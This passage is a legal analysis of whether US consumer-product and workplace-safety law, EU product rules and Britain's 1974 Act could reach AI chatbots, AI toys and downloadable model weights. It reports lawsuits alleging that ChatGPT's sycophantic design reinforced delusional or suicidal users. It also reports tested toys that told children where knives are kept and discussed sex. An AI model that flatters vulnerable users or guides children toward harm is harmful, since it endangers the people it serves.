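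The CPSC also won on the industry's voluntary standard. The trade association had adopted the standard in 1996 and revised it seven times. By 2018 the standard had largely eliminated cords on ready-made blinds, but not on custom ones. The CPSC showed that it still allowed cords long enough to wrap around a child's neck. The standard also relied on a device that held a looped cord tight against the wall, which customers could leave off. The association approved a stricter version while the CPSC was working on its rule, but that version still allowed 36 inches of exposed cord on some blinds when someone pulled the wand. The court held that the CPSC did not have to assess the unfinished draft of that version when it proposed the rule, and that the agency could aim to eliminate the risk instead of just reducing it.

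If their software counts as a consumer product, AI companies that rely on voluntary safety commitments could face the same kind of scrutiny. The CPSC would ask which injuries could still happen when a company kept its commitments. A safeguard that users can easily turn off would closely resemble the device that customers left off their blinds.

The court rejected the rule mainly because of the CPSC's cost-benefit analysis. To estimate costs, the CPSC multiplied the expected percentage increase in manufacturing costs by the average price of a blind. The rule covered custom blinds, which can cost as much as $5,000 each, but the CPSC took nearly all its prices from ready-made blinds in two retailers' online catalogs. It also made careless mistakes, such as calculating 54.4% of 134,867 shipments as zero. The court accepted the CPSC's other assumptions because it expects agencies to make educated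 guesses, but it did not accept the use of ready-made prices for custom blinds.

The CPSC estimated benefits of about $23 million, using unpublished reports of individual accidents. The court said it should have released the reports, with personal details removed, so that the industry could challenge them. The industry had reason to want them because the CPSC did not know whether the blind was custom or ready-made in 123 of the 209 cases.

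The CPSC must also justify a rule's effective date. It gave manufacturers 180 days, relying on one company that said this was plenty of time. At least 401 commenters said 180 days was not feasible, and the CPSC's own staff had recommended one or two years.

The two courts disagreed about how closely judges should review CPSC rules. The Fifth Circuit believes Congress wanted courts to take a "harder look" at these rules than at most others. The D.C. Circuit rejected that view and wrote that substantial evidence is "not a high bar". The CPSA lets companies sue either in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where they are based, so a company in Texas can choose the stricter Fifth Circuit.

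### The source of the danger and the place where people meet it

The foam and window-cord cases largely support the idea that product law depends on what causes a danger, not on where people encounter it. People are exposed to formaldehyde almost everywhere, yet the Fifth Circuit never suggested that this left the CPSC without power to regulate the foam. Nobody in the window-cord case thought it mattered that children encountered the danger in homes all over the country. In the COVID-19 case, by contrast, the spread of the virus outside work was central to the decision against OSHA.

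Widespread background exposure still makes the CPSC's job harder, because the agency has to show what the product adds. OSHA must similarly compare risk at work with risk elsewhere. The cause of each window cord strangulation was visible, so the CPSC could use 209 accidents to show that cords were dangerous. With foam, it could not establish the size of the cancer risk from measurements in 1,164 homes.

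Place also mattered in *Gulf South*. The CPSC had received only one complaint about a school and had not investigated it, and its cancer estimate assumed 16 hours of exposure every day, which no pupil would get at school. Clark therefore found no support for extending the ban to schools. He also held that, since all the real evidence concerned homes, the CPSC should have used the Federal Hazardous Substances Act, which covers household products and gives companies a formal hearing with cross-examination. The CPSC had left out offices and other buildings partly because the CPSA bars it from regulating risks that OSHA could sufficiently reduce. The place where people are exposed to a danger can thus determine which statute applies and how far the evidence extends, even though the danger doesn't have to be specific to one kind of place.

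A law that regulates risks by their source cannot address a source that Congress has excluded. Few products have caused more deaths than tobacco, and the source of the smoke was clear, but the CPSC could not regulate tobacco because Congress had left it out of the statutes the agency enforces.

For AI, the hardest cases would probably resemble the foam more than the window cords. People harmed themselves long before chatbots existed, so distressing reports could show that a chatbot had a problem without showing how much it increased the risk. People who report harm are also not a random sample of users, just as the 827 households that complained were not a random sample of foam owners. The CPSC would need to compare users with similar people who did not use the chatbot, or at least find out how often such harm occurred among all users. The company would probably hold most of that data.

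## Chatbots and AI toys: whether software is a consumer product

The CPSC would have to show that it may regulate chatbots before it could investigate how often they lead to injuries. The agency accepts that a toy or robot containing AI is a consumer product. It does not appear to have claimed authority over chatbots that people open in a browser, and its acting chairman denies that the agency can regulate most of what an AI toy says.

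### "Any article, or component part thereof"

The U.S. Congress defined a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" produced or distributed either for sale to consumers or for their "personal use, consumption or enjoyment". Because of the second half of the definition, a chatbot would not be exempt merely because it is free. The place of use hardly matters either, because the definition covers use in homes, in schools, in recreation "or otherwise". It is harder to say whether software is an "article".

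In ordinary English an article is usually a physical thing. The Federal Circuit appeals court read the word that way in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a dispute over digital models of teeth that a company in Pakistan had sent to Texas over the internet. Two of the three judges held that a 1930 trade law on imported "articles" covered only material things. A software company would certainly cite the decision, though it does not control the meaning of the CPSA. The company could also point out that the items Congress excluded from the definition of a consumer product, such as cars, pesticides, guns, aircraft, boats and food, are all physical.

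The best argument that software is a consumer product comes from the Act's purpose. Congress found that the "complexities of consumer products" often leave people unable to anticipate risks or protect themselves, which describes chatbots rather well. Since *Loper Bright*, though, a court would start with the word "article" and would probably conclude that software alone is not one.

The term "component part" is more useful to the CPSC. The software inside a robot vacuum cleaner is as much a part of it as the motor. An AI toy often sends a child's words to a model on a distant server and plays back the reply. The model is then outside the toy, but the toy can't hold a conversation without it. The CPSC may not need to decide whether such a model is a component, because the toy is a consumer product either way and the agency can require it to be safe wherever its software runs.

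Four kinds of AI product show where the definition of a consumer product is likely to stop applying. The fourth comes in two forms, because people can either use a model over the internet or download its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model.

| Item | Consumer product? | What the CPSC could probably regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Toy with a built-in chatbot | Yes | The toy and its software, where they create a risk of injury |
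| Home robot | Yes | Its movement, strength and heat, and the software that controls them |
| Phone app | The phone is, but the app alone probably is not | An app that makes a physical product dangerous, for example by switching on a stove |
| Model used over the internet | Probably not | Very little, unless the model operates a consumer product |
| Model downloaded as weights | Probably not, though a stored copy is closer to an article | Very little, unless someone builds the model into a consumer product |

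These distinctions don't closely match differences in danger. If a company sold a model's weights on a memory stick, the stick would be an article, but the model would be no more dangerous than the same file sent over the internet. A talking teddy bear and a phone app could give a child the same bad advice from the same model, but the CPSC would have a clear claim to authority only over the bear.

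The CPSA excludes a therapy chatbot that legally counts as a medical device and an assistant built into a car. The Act's definition of a consumer product also leaves out articles that consumers do not customarily buy or use, so a model that a developer licenses only to businesses would probably be excluded even if software could be an article.

### Software that makes a product dangerous

The CPSC has treated software mainly as something that can change how a physical product behaves. Its 2018 paper *The Internet of Things and Consumer Product Hazards* used "hazardization" to mean a safe product becoming dangerous because of a malicious, incorrect or careless change to its code. Its examples include a robot vacuum cleaner that suddenly runs much faster than expected, and a home security system that fails to install an update and turns off the smoke alarms without any alert.

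The notice listed the hazards the agency had in mind, including fire, burns, shocks, falls and cuts, and said the CPSC would not address privacy or the security of personal data. A later staff paper, CPSC's *Status Report to the Commission on the Internet of Things*, limited that exclusion to cases "absent an associated unreasonable risk of injury". The agency could therefore act on a security flaw that let a stranger turn on someone's oven, but not on one that only exposed the owner's personal data.

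In 2019 Elliot Kaye, then a commissioner, published voluntary best practices. According to the law firm Mintz (2019), they covered "devices, software and systems used with" connected products. That wording describes software as something used with a product and leaves open whether software could itself be a product.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), a report that the commissioners did not review or adopt, CPSC staff wrote that no statute authorizes the agency to regulate AI applications specifically, but that it has authority over consumer products with AI built into them. They also saw a difficulty with testing. A laboratory can test one toaster and assume that the next will behave the same way, but a product that learns from its user or receives updates may change after it passes the test. Speakers at a CPSC forum that year said this also makes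 accidents harder to investigate, since the product may have changed by the time anyone examines it.

### Which harms count as a risk of injury

All of those examples involve a device that does something dangerous. A chatbot usually causes harm by influencing what a person does, and the CPSC's acting chairman has taken a narrow view of the agency's authority over such cases. In a February 16 speech to the toy industry, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Feldman (2026) said the agency was "not a content regulator". He said it cannot address mental, emotional or psychological harm, or "physical harm that is not proximately caused by a ...".

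The first limit is plausible. The CPSA covers serious illness, and someone could fairly argue that this includes severe depression. But Feldman said the agency had always understood its mission as preventing physical injury, and courts give some weight to a consistent interpretation. The Fifth Circuit's recent narrow reading of "illnesses" in the OSH Act would also support his position.

The second limit has less basis in the statute, which covers risks "associated with" consumer products and does not mention physical characteristics. In 1993 the CPSC required cigarette lighters to be child-resistant, even though the risk depended on a child choosing to play with one. Under CPSC regulations, a product can also be defective because of its warnings or instructions, which are only words. A toy that tells a four-year-old how to light a match is fairly similar to a toy with a dangerous instruction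 leaflet. The main difference is that the talking toy's instructions concern someone else's product. Feldman's wording may also cover the talking toy, because talking is how it operates, unless he meant "physical" to qualify "operation" as well.

**Self-harm.** A suicide is a death, so the harm meets the definition on any reading. The dispute would be about whether the conversation caused the death and, for a chatbot with no toy or robot attached, whether there was a consumer product. The CPSC would need evidence comparing users with non-users, of the kind it lacked for foam insulation.

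Fraud is much easier to classify because the CPSA does not cover financial losses. It does not apply when a chatbot helps a swindler empty a pensioner's bank account, however many people lose money.

**Harm to other people.** The Act protects "the public", so the person in danger does not have to be the user. Two lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, involve alleged harm to people who were not using the chatbot. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a claim that ChatGPT helped a man plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed the plaintiff's husband. In the other suit, the plaintiff says ChatGPT reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions while he stalked her. Death is plainly an injury, but humiliation and fear probably are not, at least on Feldman's reading.

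A company would answer that the attacker, not the product, caused the injury. This objection is strong when an adult knowingly commits a crime, and it would apply equally to a much larger attack on the public. It is weaker when the user is a small child or seriously ill, because a manufacturer can foresee that such users may not exercise normal judgment.

Classifying ChatGPT as a consumer product would matter even if the CPSC never ordered a recall, because the CPSA requires companies to report dangerous products. The complaint in the stalking case, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account, and that an employee restored it the next day. Under that classification, OpenAI would have to consider whether a series of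 such episodes triggered the duty to report. At present it has no such duty under the CPSA unless a court interprets "article" more broadly.

### AI toys in 2025 and 2026

The CPSC had an opportunity to apply its authority to AI toys in November 2025, when the U.S. Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organization, published tests of Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025), the bear told researchers where to find potentially dangerous objects and discussed sex in explicit terms. OpenAI suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy of Singapore. FoloToy said on November 19 that it had withdrawn the bear, but by the end of the month it was selling the bear again with what it called stronger safety modules.

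In January 2026, three Democratic senators urged the CPSC to act on AI toys, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*. Mondaq's *Playtime With AI?* reports that they wanted an answer by the end of the month and that the CPSC had issued no formal guidance on such toys. The senators asked whether AI toys inhibit creativity, disrupt children's understanding of relationships, and collect sensitive information while they appear to be switched off. None of these is a physical injury, so Feldman could easily reply that they fall outside the CPSC's authority.

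In his February speech, he said that the CPSC's injury data contained no evidence that AI in toys had hurt a child, and that the agency would act if credible physical risks appeared. The absence of injuries is reassuring, but the agency can legally order a recall before anyone gets hurt. The injury data may also miss some cases, since a hospital that treats a burned child might never learn that a toy had explained how to use the matches.

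Feldman asked industry to write the standards instead, through the committee responsible for ASTM F963, a voluntary toy standard that Congress made mandatory. The CPSC also enforces updates to it. If the committee required AI toys to refuse to help children find knives, the agency could enforce that requirement without its usual rulemaking. But Feldman wants standards consistent with his reading of the Act, which would discourage requirements on sexual content or emotional dependence.

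PIRG found the same problems the following winter, when it tested seven AI toys. Two of them provided sexually explicit information and instructions for finding dangerous household items, according to National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety*. One of the two, a plush panda, told testers where people usually keep knives. CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids* reports that Walmart and Macy's removed two of the tested toys from sale. Seven toys are too few to show how common the problem is, and testers who try to provoke bad answers will get more of them than most children would.

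States and retailers have gone further than the CPSC. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* reports that New York has adopted a five-year ban on selling toys that contain AI chatbots, and California a four-year moratorium on companion-chatbot toys for children under 16. Amazon now requires approval for AI toys sold on its site. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Parents warned to avoid risky AI toys* (2026) reports that more than 150 groups and experts want Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys, and that a bill in Congress would ban them nationwide.

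Maryland legislators proposed a less drastic bill in February 2026 that would require a child safety assessment before a toy goes on sale, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation (Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026)). Feldman's position makes such laws easier to defend. A federal safety standard can displace state rules aimed at the same risk of injury, but the CPSC cannot easily displace rules about a risk it says it has no power to regulate.

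### A smaller and less independent agency

Congress designed the CPSC as an independent commission of five members, with no more than three from one party. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democrats. The two Republicans, Feldman and Douglas Dziak, delegated nearly all the commission's powers to the chairman before Dziak left that August. Feldman then ran the agency alone for about a year. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions* noted that no court had decided whether the delegation was lawful.

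The CPSA lets the president remove a commissioner only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a similar protection for Federal Trade Commission members was unconstitutional. The Fourth Circuit applied that ruling to the CPSC in September and upheld the dismissals of three commissioners, as Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026) reports. The CPSC is still an independent agency under the statute, but the president can now remove its members without cause.

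The commission regained a quorum on September 8, when Brien Lorenze joined Feldman and Karen Sessions (CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026)). Feldman's term ended in October, although he may stay for up to another year. On November 10 Trump nominated him as permanent chairman and to a new seven-year term, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026). If one of the three left, the remaining two could conduct business for only six months.

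The administration also wants to move the CPSC into the Department of Health and Human Services. In its April 2026 budget request, it repeated the proposal, acknowledged that the move would need legislation, and sought $135 million for the CPSC, down from nearly $151 million (Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026)). Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* describes a joint letter opposing the move from well over 100 groups and other stakeholders. As of December 2026, Congress has not passed the legislation, so the CPSC remains a separate agency.

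Covington's *The CPSC Under Presidential Control* (2026) expects the agency's policy to change more sharply from one administration to the next because it has lost its independence. A future president could appoint commissioners who think the agency has authority over AI conversations. They would be free to abandon Feldman's position, which he set out in a speech, not a rule, but a court might hold the sudden change against them.

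### What the injury lawsuits decide

People who believe a chatbot harmed them have sued without waiting for a regulator to act. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, published by the free speech organization FIRE, cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Many rely on product liability, the branch of state law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. Plaintiffs in these cases have to show that the chatbot is a product rather than a service, and that they are suing over its design rather than over protected speech.

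The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a federal trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional personalities. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She found that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component part.

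Lawyers have described the ruling differently. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court decided that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The first description is closer to what Conway wrote. But she was deciding only whether the case could continue, and the parties settled before the plaintiff had to prove a defect.

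A California judge made a similar distinction in a social media case. A jury had found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child, and on June 9, 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had hurt the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform" (Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). Meta expects to win on appeal.

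Design is harder to separate from speech in a chatbot than on social media. A social media company can remove endless scrolling without changing any posts. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI complain of a "sycophantic design", meaning that ChatGPT agrees too readily with its users, including users who are delusional or suicidal. That tendency is a matter of design because the company chose it when it trained the model, but it appears only in the words the model produces. Age checks, parental alerts and a rule that ends dangerous conversations are easier to regulate without judging opinions.

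FIRE warns that broad liability would lead developers to withhold useful information. It relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after trusting a guidebook about which mushrooms were safe to eat. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. FIRE's argument is persuasive for a chatbot that answers factual questions, but less so for one that poses as a teenager's girlfriend. The *Winter* court itself suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what its makers designed it to do.

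The largest group of cases is now in San Francisco, where a court agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT. In those cases, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service". *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against the company in October. Some plaintiffs may also face a limit like Feldman's. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a product liability claim over gambling addiction because the state's law requires a physical injury.

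None of these rulings binds the CPSC, and rulings by trial courts do not bind other courts either. Judges in injury cases decide what "product" means under state law in order to compensate one person, while the agency has to apply the wording of the CPSA. A judge could conclude that a chatbot is a product under Florida law but not an "article" under the federal statute. The CPSA also bars litigants in injury cases from using the agency's failure to act as evidence.

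The lawsuits could still help the CPSC by producing internal documents and medical evidence that it would struggle to collect itself. The CPSA also requires a manufacturer to report to the agency when at least three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same product end in settlements or wins for the plaintiffs within a set two-year period. OpenAI could reach that number fairly quickly, but the duty would apply only if ChatGPT were a consumer product.

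### European law names software

The European Union has avoided much of this argument by writing broader definitions. Its General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers any "item" intended for consumers or likely to be used by them, whether or not they pay for it. Safety assessments must consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where relevant. The preamble uses the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental well-being, so a European regulator has a better basis than the CPSC for acting against a toy that harms a child psychologically. However, the regulation's definition of a product does not mention software, and a company could still dispute whether a chatbot on its own is an item.

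The revised Product Liability Directive settles that point for compensation claims by expressly including software in its definition of a product. It differs from the American rules in several other ways:

- Compensation is available for medically recognized psychological damage as well as physical injury, and for people who were not using the product.
- A component can be intangible, and it can be a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The model behind a talking bear fits that description well.
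- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses or invasions of privacy on their own, so most fraud falls outside it. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist who shares a model's weights but probably not a company that releases them to promote its business.

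The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a state is late, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Products already on the market remain under the 1985 rules, although a substantial software update can bring a product under the new ones. The transition could therefore be short for AI models that companies revise every few months.

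Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) wrote *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. They described general product safety rules as a "safety net" for systems that the Act does not classify as high-risk. The traditional method of product safety starts from particular harms and works backward to precautions, and they doubted that it suits AI because a general-purpose model can cause a vast range of harms. They preferred to rely on liability, divided between the developers of a system and the businesses that deploy it. Dividing liability makes sense for AI toys, since OpenAI trained the model and FoloToy chose to put it in a teddy bear. But liability does less to prevent rare and very large harms, because no company could pay for them.

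### How a recall would work

Suppose a child in Ohio had asked a Kumma bear where the knives were, followed its directions and cut herself badly. The CPSC would first have to identify a manufacturer. FoloToy, which made the bear, is in Singapore, but the CPSA also treats importers as manufacturers, so the agency could pursue an American importer. It could also order a retailer to stop selling the bear. It could try to treat OpenAI as the manufacturer of a component part, but OpenAI would reply that it supplied an online service and never shipped an article.

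Repair would be the obvious remedy, and customers would not have to return the bear. FoloToy could use a software update to switch to a different model, add filters or limit the bear to approved topics. The maker of the Onewheel, an electric skateboard linked to several deaths, used a similar remedy in 2023, when it recalled about 300,000 boards and fixed most models with an update that warned riders when they were near the board's limits.

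A chatbot repair would be harder to verify than a skateboard repair. An engineer can check that a skateboard gives its warning, but a chatbot may refuse a question nine times and answer it the tenth. PIRG found that safeguards in some toys could weaken over time. The CPSC would need to specify a test, perhaps thousands of simulated conversations of realistic length, and repeat it whenever the company changed the model.

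The legal process is also slow. If the company refused to cooperate, the CPSC would have to bring a case against it, and the last recall case to go through the full process lasted from August 2012 to August 2021, according to Mondaq's *Bill That Would Have Given CPSC Fast Lane For Ordering Recalls*. Nearly all recalls are therefore voluntary, and companies agree to them partly because the agency can otherwise publish its own warning. OpenAI cut off FoloToy within days of PIRG's report. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can stop a dangerous toy far faster than the CPSC can, but it can also restore access at any time.

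A developer loses that kind of control once it publishes a model's weights and people download them. A toymaker that stored an open model inside each bear could still update the bears that connect to the internet and offer refunds for the rest. The model's developer could remove its own copy of the weights, post a warning and release a safer version, but it could not delete the copies on other people's computers. It would not know who had them, and there would be nothing to refund, because the copies were free.

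Federal law prohibits anyone from selling a recalled product, so if a court accepted that a model's weights were a consumer product, a recall might at least stop American companies from selling new copies or toys that contained them. Ordinary recalls also leave many dangerous products in people's homes, as the foam insulation ban did, but weights can be copied, so anyone with one remaining copy could distribute the model again.

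## Britain: a workplace statute that protects the public

OSHA can act against a dangerous AI model only where it endangers employees, and the CPSC only where a consumer product is involved. Britain's main workplace safety law, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, has neither restriction. Section 3(1) requires every employer to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that its business does not expose people it doesn't employ to risks to their health or safety. They can be patients, passers-by or people on the other side of town.

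A breach is a criminal offence. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, shares enforcement with other bodies, including local councils. The Court of Appeal set out what each side must prove in *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015). The prosecutor must prove that people outside the employer's workforce faced a material risk arising from its undertaking. The employer must then show that it probably took every reasonably practicable step to eliminate or reduce the risk. Under a test that dates from a 1949 mining case, a precaution is reasonably practicable unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

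### Risk without injury

In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the London Science Museum's conviction under section 3. Inspectors had found Legionella, the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, in two cooling towers on one of the museum's buildings. Such towers can release droplets that carry the bacteria into the street. Nobody had fallen ill, and the museum argued that the prosecution had to prove that people outside had inhaled the bacteria, or at least that the bacteria had been in the air they could breathe. Lord Justice Steyn held instead that "risks" has its ordinary meaning of possible danger, so it was enough that the bacteria might escape. He thought the museum's reading would make the section much harder to enforce.

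Other cooling towers did make people ill. A judgment published by The National Archives describes a 2002 outbreak of Legionnaires' disease around Barrow-in-Furness, in northwest England. The source was the cooling system of a building that included a theatre, and the local council pleaded guilty under section 3. In the United States, federal OSHA could not have cited a local council. If a private company had run the building, OSHA could have protected the people who worked there but could not have cited the company for endangering the rest of the town.

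### What belongs to an undertaking

Associated Octel ran a large chemical plant in Ellesmere Port. In June 1990, during the annual shutdown, a contractor's employee was cleaning the lining of a tank with acetone from an old paint bucket. His light bulb broke and ignited the vapor, burning him badly. Octel argued that it was not responsible because it had no right to control how an independent contractor did its work.

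The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this argument in 1996. As The Independent's *Employer guilty over injury to contractor* (1996) reports, Lord Hoffmann said that section 3 imposes a duty on the employer itself. Octel's liability therefore depended on whether the activity was part of its undertaking, not on whether it was legally answerable for the contractor's mistakes. Repairing the tank was part of running a chemical plant, so Octel had to insist on whatever reasonably practicable precautions the job required. It already made contractors get a permit for each task, but the prosecution had evidence that its staff treated the permits as a formality.

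Whether an activity belongs to an undertaking is a question of fact, normally decided by a jury. One piece of evidence is the employer's control over the place and conditions of the work, which the regulator, HSE, describes in *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* as very important, though not always decisive.

### Everyday risks in a playground and at an airport

Section 3 would be almost unlimited if every conceivable danger counted as a risk. The Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in 2008, in the case of James Porter, a private school headmaster. A three-year-old had jumped from brick steps between two playgrounds and injured his head. He later died of an infection he caught in the hospital. A jury had convicted Porter of exposing the child to a risk by supervising the playground inadequately.

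The court quashed the conviction. According to Estates Gazette, Porter had run the school for 29 years without a previous accident on the steps, and nobody could fault their construction. In a passage quoted in *Regina v Porter*, Lord Justice Moses said that no single test separates real risks from hypothetical ones, and that a jury must weigh factors such as whether accidents have happened before in circumstances that recur every day. He described a child slipping or jumping as part of "everyday life", which suggested that the school had not exposed the boy to a real risk.

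Later that year, the House of Lords gave a similar account of risk in *R v Chargot*, a case about a worker who died when his dumper truck overturned and its load buried him. Lord Hope said that the law "concerns itself with risks that are material", meaning those that a reasonable person would recognize and guard against. He did not set a numerical threshold like OSHA's one in a thousand. The Lords rejected the defendants' argument that prosecutors must identify exactly what an employer did wrong. But according to SHP, a safety magazine, they accepted that prosecutors might need more evidence where nobody had been hurt.

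In the 2015 case, C-T Aviation, a small engineering firm that had redesigned the roads outside the terminal at Luton Airport, tried to turn Porter's success into a general defense. In May 2009 a truck killed Mary Whiting, 79, on one of the new pedestrian crossings. The crossing had no lines to make vehicles stop short of it, and a gap in the railings let people step into the road beside it. The firm argued that society tolerates the risk of vehicles hitting pedestrians, so the risk could not be material unless something at this crossing increased it.

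The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. The jury had to decide whether this crossing exposed people to a material risk, and the design flaws were ample evidence that it did. The judges also saw "considerable force" in the prosecution's argument that similar risks elsewhere cannot be a complete defense, since an employer could otherwise always point to somewhere with lower standards.

British judges use "everyday" differently from the US Supreme Court, which held in 2022 that OSHA cannot regulate an everyday danger unless a job or workplace makes it a special one. In Britain, how common a risk is serves as one piece of evidence about whether a business has exposed anyone to a real risk. The two approaches will often lead to the same result. Luton's crossing had particular defects, so the American test might also have allowed regulation if the victim had been an employee. The approaches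 differ most when a business creates a serious danger that is no worse than the same danger elsewhere. For example, a badly designed crossing can break British law even if every other crossing in town is equally bad.

### Would section 3 apply to an AI developer?

No court appears to have applied section 3 to the release of an AI model. Suppose a London company releases a model that can guide an untrained person through making a poisonous gas, and a user in Leeds poisons the neighbors.

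Under Lord Hoffmann's test, releasing the model is almost certainly part of the company's undertaking, because making models available is its business. A hospital that uses the model has its own undertaking and owes its patients a duty, which it would not owe them under the OSH Act. But location could be a serious obstacle, because the 1974 Act generally applies only to work in Great Britain. A company that built and released its model in California would have a strong argument that the 1974 Act did not apply, even if the victims were British.

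How a developer releases a model also matters. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is still conducting its undertaking each time the model answers a question. If it publishes the weights, it has no control over what happens afterwards. The Luton case suggests that a firm can still be liable after its control ends, because C-T Aviation had finished its work about two months before the accident. But that firm accepted that its undertaking included the design, so the judges did not have to decide the point, which an AI company would surely contest.

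The developer would also say that the poisoner, not the model, created the danger. Other people's mistakes did not protect the defendants at Ellesmere Port or Luton. The contractor's employee had brought the paint bucket, and the truck driver had moved off without seeing Whiting. A separate jury, however, acquitted the driver of careless driving. The offence is exposing people to a risk, so the prosecutor does not have to prove that the employer caused an injury.

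Neither case involved a deliberate crime. A court would probably not treat misuse as an automatic defense if the developer could foresee it and had practical ways to prevent it. But the prosecution would still have to show that the risk came from the undertaking. That would be much easier if the model corrected a beginner's mistakes at each step than if it added little risk by repeating instructions anyone could find in a library.

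A prosecution before anyone was hurt would be harder. The museum's bacteria were a known danger with a known route to the public, whereas a developer could argue that a catastrophe that has never happened is hypothetical. *Porter* gives that argument some support, since Moses thought the absence of past accidents highly relevant. But he was talking about steps that children had used countless times over many years. A model released last week has no comparable record, so the absence of accidents would prove little. The developer's own tests would be better evidence, particularly if they showed that beginners could follow the model's instructions.

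If the prosecution proved a material risk, the developer would have to justify its precautions. It could point to testing before release, filters, limits on who can use dangerous features, and monitoring of suspicious accounts. LCCSA's *R v HTM LTD (2006)* notes that defendants may present evidence that they took all reasonable steps to make the danger unlikely. The National Archives' *Pullen, R (on the application of) v Health & Safety Executive* explains that they cannot rely on an employee's mistake, so a developer could not defend itself by saying that an engineer had forgotten to turn on a filter. Matching competitors' safeguards might not be enough either, given what the judges said about lower standards elsewhere.

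A company that releases downloadable weights has to take nearly all its precautions before publication. If users' modifications would defeat every safeguard, the only effective precaution might be to keep the weights private. Whether that is reasonably practicable would depend on the size of the risk and what the company would lose. The court would also have to decide how to count the benefits lost by harmless users, since they are not part of the company.

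### What HSE says about AI

HSE has not claimed such a role. It published a statement on AI in January 2026, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In it, HSE says it regulates AI that affects health and safety in the workplaces where it enforces the law, and AI in the design and supply of machinery and other products for use at work. Employers must assess the risks, including cyber security threats, of AI uses that affect workplace safety, and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE thinks the 1974 Act can handle new technology because the Act sets goals without prescribing methods.

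HSE also lists a third role, "where AI impacts on HSE's role to protect people and places". That could extend to people outside the workplace, but HSE does not explain the role or mention section 3. Its projects concern industry. They cover safety systems at plants where a major accident could occur, crop-spraying equipment that uses AI to find its targets, and whether operators of critical infrastructure lose skills when they rely on AI. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes an HSE study of about 250 industrial AI applications in four areas, including maintenance and the control of machinery.

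A failure in one of those plants could hurt the public, and section 3 would then apply to the plant's operator. HSE's silence about general-purpose models suggests that it has no current plan to test the Act against a company for releasing one, although the silence does not change what the Act means.

### New South Wales names AI but protects workers

New South Wales, Australia, has written AI into its workplace safety statute. NSW Parliament passed the *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* on February 12, 2026, and it received assent six days later. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, the law defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". A business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of such systems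 does not put workers' health and safety at risk.

Mondaq's *Managing The Use Of Digital Work Systems In Government Agencies* describes a second duty, under which a business that uses a system to allocate work must consider whether the allocation leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination. This duty would help with pace-setting software, which is hard for OSHA to address under the general duty clause. Union officials with entry permits who suspect a breach will also be able to demand help inspecting a system, after giving at least 48 hours' notice.

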